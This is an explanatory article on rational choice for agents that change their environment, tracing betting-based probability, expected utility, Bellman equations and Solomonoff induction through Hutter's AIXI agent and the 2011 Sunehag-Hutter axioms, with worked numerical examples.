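# Rational choice for agents that change their environment, and its relation to AIXI

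## Bets, beliefs and utility, 1926 to 1954

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Its classical theorems concern someone who chooses once. A newer branch concerns the conditions under which an agent (a person, an animal or a program) counts as rational when it takes a series of actions, each of which can change what happens next.

In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved the central result of this branch: an agent with consistent opinions on every possible bet behaves as if it held a probabilistic model of its environment, even if nothing in its workings resembles a probability. Hutter had earlier described AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, and the theorem is relevant to why such an agent would count as rational. The theorem extends a much older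 idea, that a person's probabilities are the odds at which they would bet.

### Probability as a price

In 1926, Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the bets its holder would take. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently reached much the same idea and published his best-known account in 1937. For example, suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If someone would buy the ticket at any price below 0.3 and sell it at any price above 0.3, their degree of belief in rain is 0.3.

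So far nothing forces such prices to behave like probabilities. The argument that they should relies on a combination of bets that loses for certain, which philosophers call a Dutch book. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes a statement S to degree 0.51 and also believes its negation to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on each, for 1.02 in all, and exactly one of the tickets will pay 1. It helps to write each bet as a list of gains and losses, one for each possible outcome:

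| Bet | S is true | S is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket on S, bought at 0.51 | +0.49 | −0.51 |
| Ticket on not-S, bought at 0.51 | −0.51 | +0.49 |
| Both together | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Prices of 0.49 and 0.49 also lose the agent money, because the bookmaker buys both tickets from the agent for 0.98 and collects 1. Only prices that add up to 1 are safe. Conversely, if the prices are probabilities, no finite combination of tickets bought or sold at those prices loses money in every outcome. Each ticket has an expected gain of zero, so any finite combination does too, whereas a loss in every outcome would make the expected gain negative.

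According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey mentioned the bookmaker only in passing, and philosophers have since disagreed about what he meant to show and whether a sound version of the argument exists. One weak point is the last row of the table, because somebody may think each ticket fair and still refuse the second after buying the first, which avoids the sure loss. The argument needs the extra assumption that two acceptable bets are acceptable together, which Sunehag and Hutter later included in their axioms. Another difficulty is that most people don't value winning 100,000 a hundred times as much as winning 1,000, so the values of bets in money don't simply add up. The argument needs a scale of value on which they do.

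### Utility from preferences

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, constructed such a scale in the 1940s as part of their theory of games. They took the probabilities as given, as in roulette, and derived the values. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states their theorem for a finite set of outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over the outcomes, and the agent has preferences between lotteries. The axioms are:

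1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

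If all four hold, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

The construction assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Continuity implies that any outcome B in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. If that gamble has a 0.7 chance of the best outcome, then u(B) = 0.7. An agent offered an even chance of B or the worst outcome can, by independence, replace B with the equivalent gamble, which leaves a 0.35 chance of the best outcome and a 0.65 chance of the worst. So the agent should prefer a lottery with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst. Every lottery reduces in the same way to a chance of the best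 outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

The usual defence of transitivity is again that violating it leads to a sure loss. Levine notes that an agent with circular preferences will pay to trade around the circle and end up poorer. Completeness has no such defence and is probably the least plausible of the four axioms as a description of anyone, since people often cannot say which of two unfamiliar things they prefer. It is also the axiom that the 2011 theorem depends on most.

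Leonard Savage, an American statistician, showed in 1954 that the probabilities need not be given either. In his theory the agent has preferences between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Someone who would rather receive a prize if the Republican wins an election than the same prize if the Democrat wins evidently thinks a Republican victory more likely. From enough comparisons of this kind, and axioms to keep them consistent, Savage derived a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence. The best-known idea behind the axioms is the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would, should buy it without waiting for the election. Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg found that people break such axioms, so Sunehag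 and Hutter regard the theory as better suited to designing agents than to describing people.

### When the act changes the event

Savage's own example was a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each act leads to a different breakfast, but none affects whether the egg is rotten. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes the general pattern as a table. The agent chooses the row, and the state of the world, which is by definition beyond the agent's control, determines the column.

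A great many decisions aren't like that. Sunehag and Hutter mention a cleaning robot that earns rewards for collecting dust and must recharge its battery if it is to go on collecting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour's cleaning earns 3 and that running flat costs 10:

| | Battery runs flat | Battery lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep cleaning | −7 | 3 |
| Recharge | −10 | 0 |

The probability that the robot's battery runs flat depends on whether the robot cleans or recharges. If it is 0.5 when the robot cleans and 0.01 when it recharges, cleaning is worth 3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2 and recharging is worth −10 × 0.01 = −0.1, so the robot should recharge. If the probability were the same p for both actions, cleaning would be worth 3 − 10p and recharging −10p, and the robot should clean whatever p was, because cleaning is better by 3 whether or not the battery runs flat.

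A defender of Savage can repair the table by making the states richer. One state would be "flat if the robot cleans, but not if it recharges", another "flat either way", with four combinations in all. These states are again beyond the robot's control, so the theory applies. But the robot must now have opinions on bets about what would have happened had it acted otherwise, and nobody can ever settle such bets. The alternative is to let the probabilities depend on the act, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey did. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains that his theory improves on Savage's by covering states and acts that are probabilistically dependent.

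### Acting step by step

The robot must also choose again an hour later, and again after that. The standard description of such a sequence comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. In the notation of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent takes an action a at each time step and then receives a percept e, which consists of an observation o and a numerical reward r. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far.

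A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after each history h. In the simplest case, it picks one action with certainty. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept e after a history and the latest action. Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the probability of the whole history. The agent here has to work from the full history, because an event at the first step may matter at the thousandth. Textbook treatments usually assume instead that the agent can see the current state of the environment and that nothing earlier matters once that state is known.

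The value of a policy in an environment is the expected total of its rewards. If the process never ends, this total can be infinite, which makes it useless for comparing policies. For example, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 1 at every second step both add up to infinity. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while a reward of 1 at every second step, starting at once, has a total value of about 5.3. A higher γ makes the agent more patient. Delaying a reward by ten steps reduces it to about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9, but only to about 90% at γ = 0.99.

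Values have a recursive structure, an observation that van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, credit to the mathematician Richard Bellman's work of 1957. The value of a policy after some history is the expected next reward plus γ times the value after the longer history that results:

V(π, h) = Σₐ π(a | h) Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [r + γ · V(π, hae)]

Here hae is the history h with the new action and percept added. *Exploration Potential* (2016) defines the optimal value V(h) as the highest value that any policy can achieve from h onwards. When the agent has finitely many actions to choose from, the optimal value satisfies a similar equation, with the best action in place of the policy's average:

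V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [r + γ · V(hae)]

This is the Bellman equation. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) proves that, for a fixed γ below 1, the optimal value is its only bounded solution. Suppose two bounded solutions differ by at most D at any history. The right-hand side multiplies this difference by γ, so the solutions differ by at most γD. Repeating the step shrinks the difference to zero. The restriction to bounded solutions is needed because adding γ⁻ᵗ to the value of every history of length t gives another solution, which grows without limit and is meaningless as a value.

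### A whole policy as one choice

In a fixed environment, each policy gives every complete history a probability. The policy is therefore a lottery in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, with histories as the outcomes. Sunehag and Hutter use the same device and call it an action tree. The agent picks the tree at time 0 and collects the accumulated reward at the end. Savage had also seen that a single act can include more than one decision, as in "Break the egg into the bowl, and if it spoils the omelette, have toast."

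An agent that chooses the best whole policy at the start gives up no flexibility, because a policy already contains a response to everything the agent might learn. It also has no reason to change the policy later. Suppose that after some history h, which the agent had a positive chance of reaching, a different continuation were better than the planned one. Then a policy that followed the original plan but switched to that continuation at h would have had a higher value from the start, so the original policy would not have been the best. The argument assumes that the agent keeps the same discount factor and the same environment model, updated on what it has seen.

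Two levers make a small example. One of them always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and lever A is the good one with probability 0.6. The agent has two pulls, without discounting. A policy consists of a first pull, a second pull in case the first paid 1, and a second pull in case it paid 0, so there are eight policies:

| First pull | Next, after a 1 | Next, after a 0 | Total if A is good | Total if B is good | Value |
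| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A | A | B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A | B | A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A | B | B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | B | B | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | B | A | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B | A | B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | A | A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The two columns of totals turn each policy into a bet, which is a list of one payoff for each possible outcome. The policy's value is the bet's expected payoff when the outcomes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Always pulling A has a value of 1.2. Pulling A and switching after a 0 has a value of 1.6, and the extra 0.4 comes entirely from using the first percept.

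The Bellman equation gives the same answer by working backwards from the last pull. After the first pull the agent knows which lever is good, so the second pull is worth 1 in every case. Starting with A is therefore worth 0.6 × (1 + 1) + 0.4 × (0 + 1) = 1.6, and starting with B is worth 1.4. Working backwards takes far less computation in longer problems. With two actions and two percepts over ten steps, there are 2¹⁰²³ policies of this kind, roughly a 9 followed by 307 zeros, but only about 350,000 histories at which to compare two actions. However, the number of histories quadruples with each further step, and Savage thought it absurd to expect a person to plan a life, or even a picnic, in this way.

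In this example, pulling a lever only reveals which lever is good. If the first pull of A also jams B permanently, switching after a 0 earns nothing, and the value of the best policy that starts with A falls to 1.2. Starting with B still allows a switch and is still worth 1.4. The agent should therefore start with B, although B is less likely to pay and would be the wrong choice if there were only one pull. Both calculations depend on the figure of 0.6, which neither the Bellman equation nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies.

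## AIXI, 2000 to 2005: one agent for every computable environment

The lever example assumed that lever A was the good one with probability 0.6. Before it has any evidence, an agent in an unfamiliar environment needs such a probability for every environment it might be in. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), Hutter took these probabilities from a theory of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff had published in 1964, and combined them with the rule of choosing the policy with the highest value. The agent's name, AIXI, joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's prior belief. Hutter developed the theory in several more papers and a 2005 book.

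### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's theory concerns a sequence of bits that somebody watches without influencing it. Take a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, and let coin flips decide each bit of the program it reads. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

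M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

To avoid double counting, p includes only the bits that the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to the sum and a 20-bit program about a millionth. Short programs therefore dominate, in line with Ockham's razor, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight. For example, if a 100-bit program can print a string of a million ones, that string's prior probability is at least 2^(−100), whereas a fair coin would produce it with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

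M is a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution, because some programs stop producing output. A semimeasure gives the empty string at most 1, and gives each string at least as much as its one-symbol continuations combined. Suppose half the total weight belongs to a program that prints zeros forever, a quarter to one that prints 0 and then ones forever, and a quarter to one that prints a single 0 and then nothing. The probability that the output begins with 0 is 1, but the probabilities for 00 and 01 are 1/2 and 1/4, so a quarter is missing. Solomonoff rescaled the continuations' probabilities to sum to 1 (here, 2/3 and 1/3), while later authors have interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying or as ignorance.

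### Why the predictions converge

M is useful because it has a property called dominance. For every computable probability distribution μ, there is a constant c above zero such that M(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for every string x. This holds because a program can begin with a description of μ and use the coin flips that follow as its source of chance, so it can imitate a biased coin or a noisy instrument. If the description takes 100 bits, the coin flips produce it with probability 2^(−100), and the output then follows μ exactly, so c is at least 2^(−100).

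Suppose first that a 100-bit program prints a sequence with no randomness, such as the binary digits of π. M then gives every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100). That probability is the product of the probabilities M gives to each correct bit, given the bits before it. Whenever M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence runs.

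If μ involves chance, the same idea works with logarithms. Dominance means that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most ln(1/c) for every x. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one term for each step, and each term is at least twice the expected squared difference between the two probabilities for the next bit. The expected squared differences therefore sum to at most ½ ln(1/c), which is about 35 for a 100-bit description. Because this sum stays finite over infinitely many steps, the squared differences must shrink to zero, so M's predictions approach those of μ. Solomonoff published this result in 1978, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) bases its case for AIXI on it.

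The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Jan Leike points out in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that M's confidence in the next bit of a computable sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function, so an observer can't work out when the surprises will be over. Dominance also helps with predictions beyond the next bit. In a world where all ravens are black, an observer who uses M becomes ever more certain that they all are, including those nobody has seen yet.

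### From sequences to environments

An agent's actions affect what it perceives, so Hutter replaced programs that print a sequence with programs that answer actions. Such a program q reads the agent's first action and prints a percept, then reads the next action and prints another percept, and so on. It can't look ahead at actions the agent has yet to take. The probability of the percepts e₁ to eₘ, if the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₘ, is

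ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that answers those actions with those percepts.

The actions themselves have no probabilities in this formula, since the agent chooses them. ξ is a mixture of all the computable environments in which each environment's weight falls with the length of its description. AIXI is the agent that maximises expected reward under this mixture. At step k, with a last step m, it takes the action

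aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The parentheses after each operator contain the variable it runs over, and argmax gives the action at which the maximum occurs. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of the programs that fit the whole history, both what has already happened and the imagined part up to step m. The square bracket contains the rewards along the imagined part. Each Σ(e) takes a weighted sum over the possible percepts, and each max(a) picks the best action at that point.

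Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent chooses aₖ before it sees percept eₖ, and aₖ₊₁ afterwards. The formula is again the Bellman equation, written out in full, with ξ in place of a known environment. It needs no separate learning rule, because programs that contradict the history drop out of the last sum, which increases the relative weight of those that remain.

Hutter considers the horizon m the only significant free choice apart from the universal Turing machine. The horizon has to be long enough for the task. In a series of chess games where the only reward is 1 for each win, an agent that maximises just the next reward plays very badly, because nearly every move earns nothing.

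### A two-step example

Three environments can illustrate the formula. In Always-a, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0 at both steps. In Always-b, these rewards are swapped. In Switch, a gives 1 at step one and b gives 1 at step two. Their prior weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as if their programs were one, two and two bits long.

After the first reward the agent crosses out the environments that would have paid something else and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1:

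| First action | Reward | Probability | Belief in Always-a | Belief in Always-b | Belief in Switch | Best second action | Expected second reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | a | 2/3 |
| a | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | b | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | b | 1 |
| b | 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | a | 2/3 |

Starting with a is worth 3/4 × (1 + 2/3) + 1/4 × (0 + 1) = 1.5. Starting with b is worth 1/4 × (1 + 1) + 3/4 × (0 + 2/3) = 1.0. The agent learns the same amount either way, so the difference comes entirely from the first reward.

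AIXI's formula also gives 1.5, without rescaling anything. If the first a yields a reward of 1, choosing a again brings the total to 2 in Always-a and 1 in Switch, for a weighted sum of 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 = 1.25. Choosing b instead gives only 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1, so the formula uses 1.25. If the first a yields 0, the best second action adds 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, and the total is 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5.

### What Hutter proved

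The agent in the example is Bayes-optimal, which means that it follows the policy of highest value under its mixture. This is true by construction and says little about how the agent does in the environment it is really in. In 2002, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved two further properties, for any finite or countable class of environments and any positive weights. Both proofs use the fact that a policy's value under the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

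| Policy | Total in Always-a | Total in Always-b | Total in Switch | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes-optimal (a, then a after a 1 or b after a 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| a, then b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| b, then b | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

The Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average, but the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest. Another policy can still do better in some environments, as "a, then b" does in Switch, but its total gains can't exceed its total losses once each is multiplied by its environment's weight. In this example, "a, then b" gains 1 at weight 1/4 and loses 1 at weight 1/2. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, and Leike and Hutter later found that every policy meets it in the class of all computable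 environments.

The other property is that if some policy's average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as the horizon grows, the Bayes-optimal policy's average does too. A policy's shortfall in an environment is the gap between its value and the best possible value there. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest weighted total of shortfalls, and its weighted shortfall in any single environment is no larger than that total. Its shortfall in an environment of weight w is therefore at most 1/w times the other policy's weighted total. If the other policy's total per step goes to zero, so does the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall per step.

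The theorem is attractive because it requires only that a successful rival exists, even if nobody knows what it looks like. Its drawback is the factor 1/w, which is about 10³⁰ for an environment with a weight of 2^(−100), so the guarantee may take effect only after a very long time.

Hutter's main application was to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which only the current state matters and some policy visits every state infinitely often. An agent in such an environment can recover from any mistake. A simple policy acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m steps, estimates the probabilities from what it has seen, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With a million steps, it would explore for about 10,000. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by an amount proportional to m^(−1/3), which is 1/100 for a million steps. Because this policy's average reward approaches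 the optimum as m grows, the Bayes-optimal policy's does too.

When rewards are discounted, Hutter needed the agent to look further ahead as it ages. Weighting the reward at step k by 1/k² meets this condition, but the usual fixed discount factor γ doesn't. An agent with a fixed γ always looks about equally far ahead, so a long investigation may never be worthwhile.

### Heaven and hell

The theorem about learning does not apply to AIXI's own class, which contains every computable environment. Hutter showed this with two environments. In one, taking action 1 first leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and taking action 0 first leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0. In the other, the actions have the opposite effects. The agent's actions after the first step make no difference in either environment.

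An agent that knows its environment earns a total reward of m in m steps. Without that knowledge, it has no evidence to guide its choice, and whichever action it takes, it earns nothing in one of the two environments. If it tosses a coin, it gets half the possible reward on average in each. So no agent can approach the best possible average reward in both environments. Changing the prior doesn't help, because putting more weight on one environment leaves less for the other.

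A predictor doesn't have this problem because its guesses don't change the sequence, so it loses only one point when it predicts a bit incorrectly. An agent's actions affect what happens next, and one wrong action can lose it all the reward it could have received later.

Even when mistakes are reversible, acting can be far harder than predicting. In Hutter's other example, one action among N is correct, like a password, and every other action earns 0. If the password is 20 random bits, an agent may need about a million attempts. A predictor facing a sequence with a 20-bit program assigns the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times. The predictor's limit grows in proportion to the length of the description, while the number of attempts an agent may need grows exponentially. No agent design avoids this, because an agent can only try random passwords one after another.

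Hutter therefore expected, but had not proved, that AIXI is universally optimal when he claimed this in 2003. He suggested a weaker standard, which counts the agent's fatal first choice as one wrong decision rather than m lost rewards, and expected AIXI to meet it in every environment of practical relevance. This standard also faces an obstacle, because dominance makes AIXI's predictions converge for the actions it takes, but AIXI gets no evidence about actions it never tries, and its predictions about them may stay wrong forever. Laurent Orseau showed in 2013 that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment.

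### How far AIXI is from computable

No computer can run AIXI, in part because its universal prior is not computable. To approximate the prior M(x) of a string x, a computer could run all programs side by side and add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits prints x. The total rises towards M(x) from below, but nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x.

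A quantity is limit computable if some program makes a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, without any sign of when they are close. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) puts AIXI in this category. Leike's analysis in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* is more exact. The value of each action is limit computable, but AIXI must also choose between actions, and two of them may have exactly the same value. Improving the approximations can't settle whether two values are equal or just very close.

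Leike's upper bound for AIXI is therefore one level higher. The guesses converge if the program can also consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. In some environments in AIXI's class, an exactly optimal agent is not limit computable. Leike's lower bounds for AIXI itself are weaker. But an agent that accepts any action within a small fixed margin of the best is limit computable, so it needs no oracle.

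Leike also proved that AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of universal Turing machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's choices. Then a computable environment could run this program, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and give a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI assigns this environment some positive prior weight w. As the zeros accumulate, AIXI learns to expect no reward from its own policy, whose estimated value eventually falls below w. But deviating has an estimated value of at least w, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible value, because it would earn the full reward in this environment. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

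Hutter designed a bounded version of AIXI, called AIXItl, that can actually run. It does better than any other agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most time t per step, according to a computable criterion of Hutter's. AIXItl needs time on the order of t · 2^l, so even a limit of 100 bits multiplies the computing time by about 10³⁰.

### A measure of intelligence

If AIXI is the best agent on average, the same average can rank all other agents. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this as a definition of intelligence, which they summarised as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The Legg-Hutter score of a policy π is

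Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν), summed over every computable environment ν.

V(π, ν) is the policy's value in ν, scaled to stay finite, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. The last column in the table of three policies above is a small version of the score. AIXI has the highest score of any agent, but only because the score weights environments by AIXI's own prior, so using it as independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent would be circular. The scores of all agents also change if program lengths are measured on a different universal machine.

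*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose 14 authors include Legg and Hutter, nevertheless uses the score to describe a theoretical ceiling. The paper discusses how AI might develop from roughly median human ability (AGI) to superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything. It places both on a continuum of Legg-Hutter scores, with AIXI at the upper end as a limit that increasingly powerful systems can approach but never reach. It doesn't try to calculate any scores. It uses the continuum mainly to give "more intelligent than humans" a definite meaning, and to suggest that nothing in the theory makes human ability a natural stopping point.

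AIXI is an upper bound only on average performance over all environments. A specialised system may beat it on a given benchmark, just as "a, then b" earns 2 in Switch where the Bayes-optimal policy earns 1. AIXI also begins with no data, so Genewein and colleagues compare it to a model's architecture and training algorithm. A fair comparison with a trained language model would first give AIXI all of the model's training data.

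Another objection, which Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, is that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure of usefulness in this one. They consider restricting the measure to tasks that humans care about, now or in future. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, so they also mention simply giving such tasks more weight.

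## The axioms of 2011: from accepted bets to probabilities

The universal prior gives an agent probabilities to start from, but it doesn't explain why the agent should have probabilities at all, instead of, for example, a list of rules or a habit of avoiding risk. Sunehag and Hutter derived probabilities from which bets the agent accepts. In the simplest case, the agent is about to observe one of m possible outcomes and can't affect which one.

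In a bet x = (x₁, …, xₘ), the number xᵢ is the agent's gain or loss if outcome i occurs. The acceptance set Z contains all the bets that the agent is willing to accept. The agent may be equally willing to reject some of these, if it doesn't mind either way. Sunehag and Hutter call the agent rational if it meets four conditions:

1. Completeness: the agent has an opinion on every bet. Each x is acceptable, rejectable or both.
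2. Symmetry: x is acceptable if and only if −x, the other side of the same bet, is rejectable.
3. Adding: scaling acceptable bets and adding them together gives another acceptable bet. If x and y are in Z, and λ and γ are at least 0, then λx + γy is in Z.
4. Sure gains and losses: the agent accepts any bet that can't lose, and never accepts a bet that loses in every outcome. If xᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, then x is in Z. If xᵢ < 0 for every i, then x is not in Z.

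According to their theorem, exactly one probability distribution p₁, …, pₘ then fits the agent's behaviour. The agent accepts x whenever the expected reward Σ pᵢxᵢ is positive and refuses x whenever it is negative.

An agent that accepts both (2, −3) and (−3, 2) can't meet all four conditions. The adding axiom requires it to accept their sum, (−1, −1), too, but the axiom on sure losses rules this out because the sum loses in every outcome. No probabilities justify accepting both bets either, because (2, −3) is worth accepting only if p₁ is at least 0.6, and (−3, 2) only if p₁ is at most 0.4. An agent can consistently refuse both bets. For example, if it thinks the outcomes are equally likely, it expects to lose 0.5 on each.

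Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, a companion paper, add that the conclusion fails without any one of the axioms. Simple agents illustrate this:

| Axiom violated | An agent that satisfies the other three |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | Accepts what can't lose, rejects what can't gain, and has no opinion on anything else |
| Symmetry | Accepts what can't lose and rejects everything else |
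| Adding | Accepts any bet in which at least as many outcomes win as lose |
| Sure gains and losses | Accepts every bet |

The agent that counts winning outcomes can accept bets that together lose in every outcome. With three outcomes, it accepts (1, 1, −5), (1, −5, 1) and (−5, 1, 1), which add up to (−3, −3, −3).

### Why the axioms imply probabilities

With two outcomes, each bet is a point on a plane, with the reward for outcome 1 on the horizontal axis and the reward for outcome 2 on the vertical axis. Suppose an agent is indifferent to (7, −3), so that it accepts both this bet and its opposite, (−7, 3). By scaling, it accepts every bet on the line through these two points, which also passes through the origin.

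Any bet above this line is a bet on the line plus a sure gain. For example, (8, −2) is (7, −3) plus (1, 1), so the agent accepts it. A bet below the line, such as (6, −4), is a bet on the line minus a sure gain. If the agent accepted (6, −4), it would also have to accept (6, −4) plus (−7, 3), which is (−1, −1), a sure loss. So the agent accepts every bet above the line and none below it.

The arrow from the origin to (3, 7) is at right angles to the line, because 3 × 7 + 7 × (−3) = 0. Dividing (3, 7) by 10, so that the entries sum to 1, gives the agent's probabilities, (0.3, 0.7). A bet is above the line exactly when 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ is positive. One indifference therefore determines the agent's response to every bet that is not on the line.

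The general proof can't begin with a bet to which the agent is indifferent, because it first has to show that there is a boundary between accepting and rejecting. It takes five steps:

1. The adding axiom makes Z a convex cone, which is a set that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. By symmetry, the rejectable bets form the mirror image of this cone, −Z. By completeness, the two cones together fill the whole space.
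2. The cones can overlap only at their edges. Suppose a bet x were strictly inside both. Then x and −x would both be strictly inside Z, and adding them would put a small ball around the origin inside Z. By scaling, Z would contain every bet, including sure losses.
3. Two convex sets whose interiors don't overlap have a flat boundary between them, which mathematicians call a separating hyperplane. With two outcomes it is a line, and with three it is a plane. It passes through the origin, because the zero bet is both acceptable and rejectable.
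4. A bet strictly on the acceptable side can't be in −Z, so it must be in Z. Z is therefore everything on one side of the hyperplane, together with some or all of the hyperplane itself.
5. Let p be the arrow at right angles to the hyperplane, pointing into Z. The agent accepts a free ticket that pays 1 in outcome i and nothing otherwise, so pᵢ can't be negative. Dividing p by the sum of its entries turns them into probabilities. There is only one such p, because a hyperplane has only one perpendicular direction.

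The axioms do not fully determine which bets an agent accepts on the hyperplane, where the expected reward is zero. An agent with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 may accept (7, −3) and refuse (−7, 3), or accept both. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a strictly rational agent is indifferent only to the zero bet, but their axioms do not require this. An agent that is certain of outcome 1 may even accept (0, −1), on which it can lose but never gain.

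The same result can also be read as a theorem about markets. *Constructive Probability* (Albanese, 2026) identifies de Finetti's theorem on betting with the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, and proves both at once with the same kind of geometry. If no combination of trades can gain without risking a loss, there is a probability distribution under which every trade has an expected gain of zero. This condition excludes combinations that might gain and can't lose, as well as those certain to gain, so the distribution gives every outcome a strictly positive probability.

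Sunehag and Hutter call the agent's probabilities implicit, because the agent may be a human, a dog, a computer or just a set of rules. The theorem doesn't show that the agent holds these probabilities as beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raises the same problem for Savage's theorem, since another formula may fit the same choices and describe the agent's psychology better. It nevertheless says that the best explanation of such choices is usually that the agent has roughly those beliefs.

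The same opinions also determine how the agent chooses between bets. Preferring x to y means accepting the bet x − y. If the agent prefers x to y and y to z, the adding axiom implies that it prefers x to z, because (x − y) + (y − z) = x − z. Given any finite number of bets, the agent picks one with the highest expected reward.

### Bayes' rule from called-off bets

The agent's probabilities for part of an outcome come from looking at only some of the bets in Z. Sunehag and Hutter imagine two horse races. Suppose that A or B will win the first race and C or D the second, and that the agent's acceptance set corresponds to these invented probabilities:

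| | C wins the second race | D wins the second race | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wins the first race | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B wins the first race | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A bookmaker offers a bet on the first race alone, with a reward of 3 if A wins and a loss of 2 if B wins. The agent can treat this as a bet on both races that pays the same whoever wins the second. The bet's expected reward is 3 × (0.3 + 0.1) − 2 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0, so the agent's odds on the first race correspond to a probability of 0.4 for A, which is the marginal probability, the sum of the probabilities in A's row.

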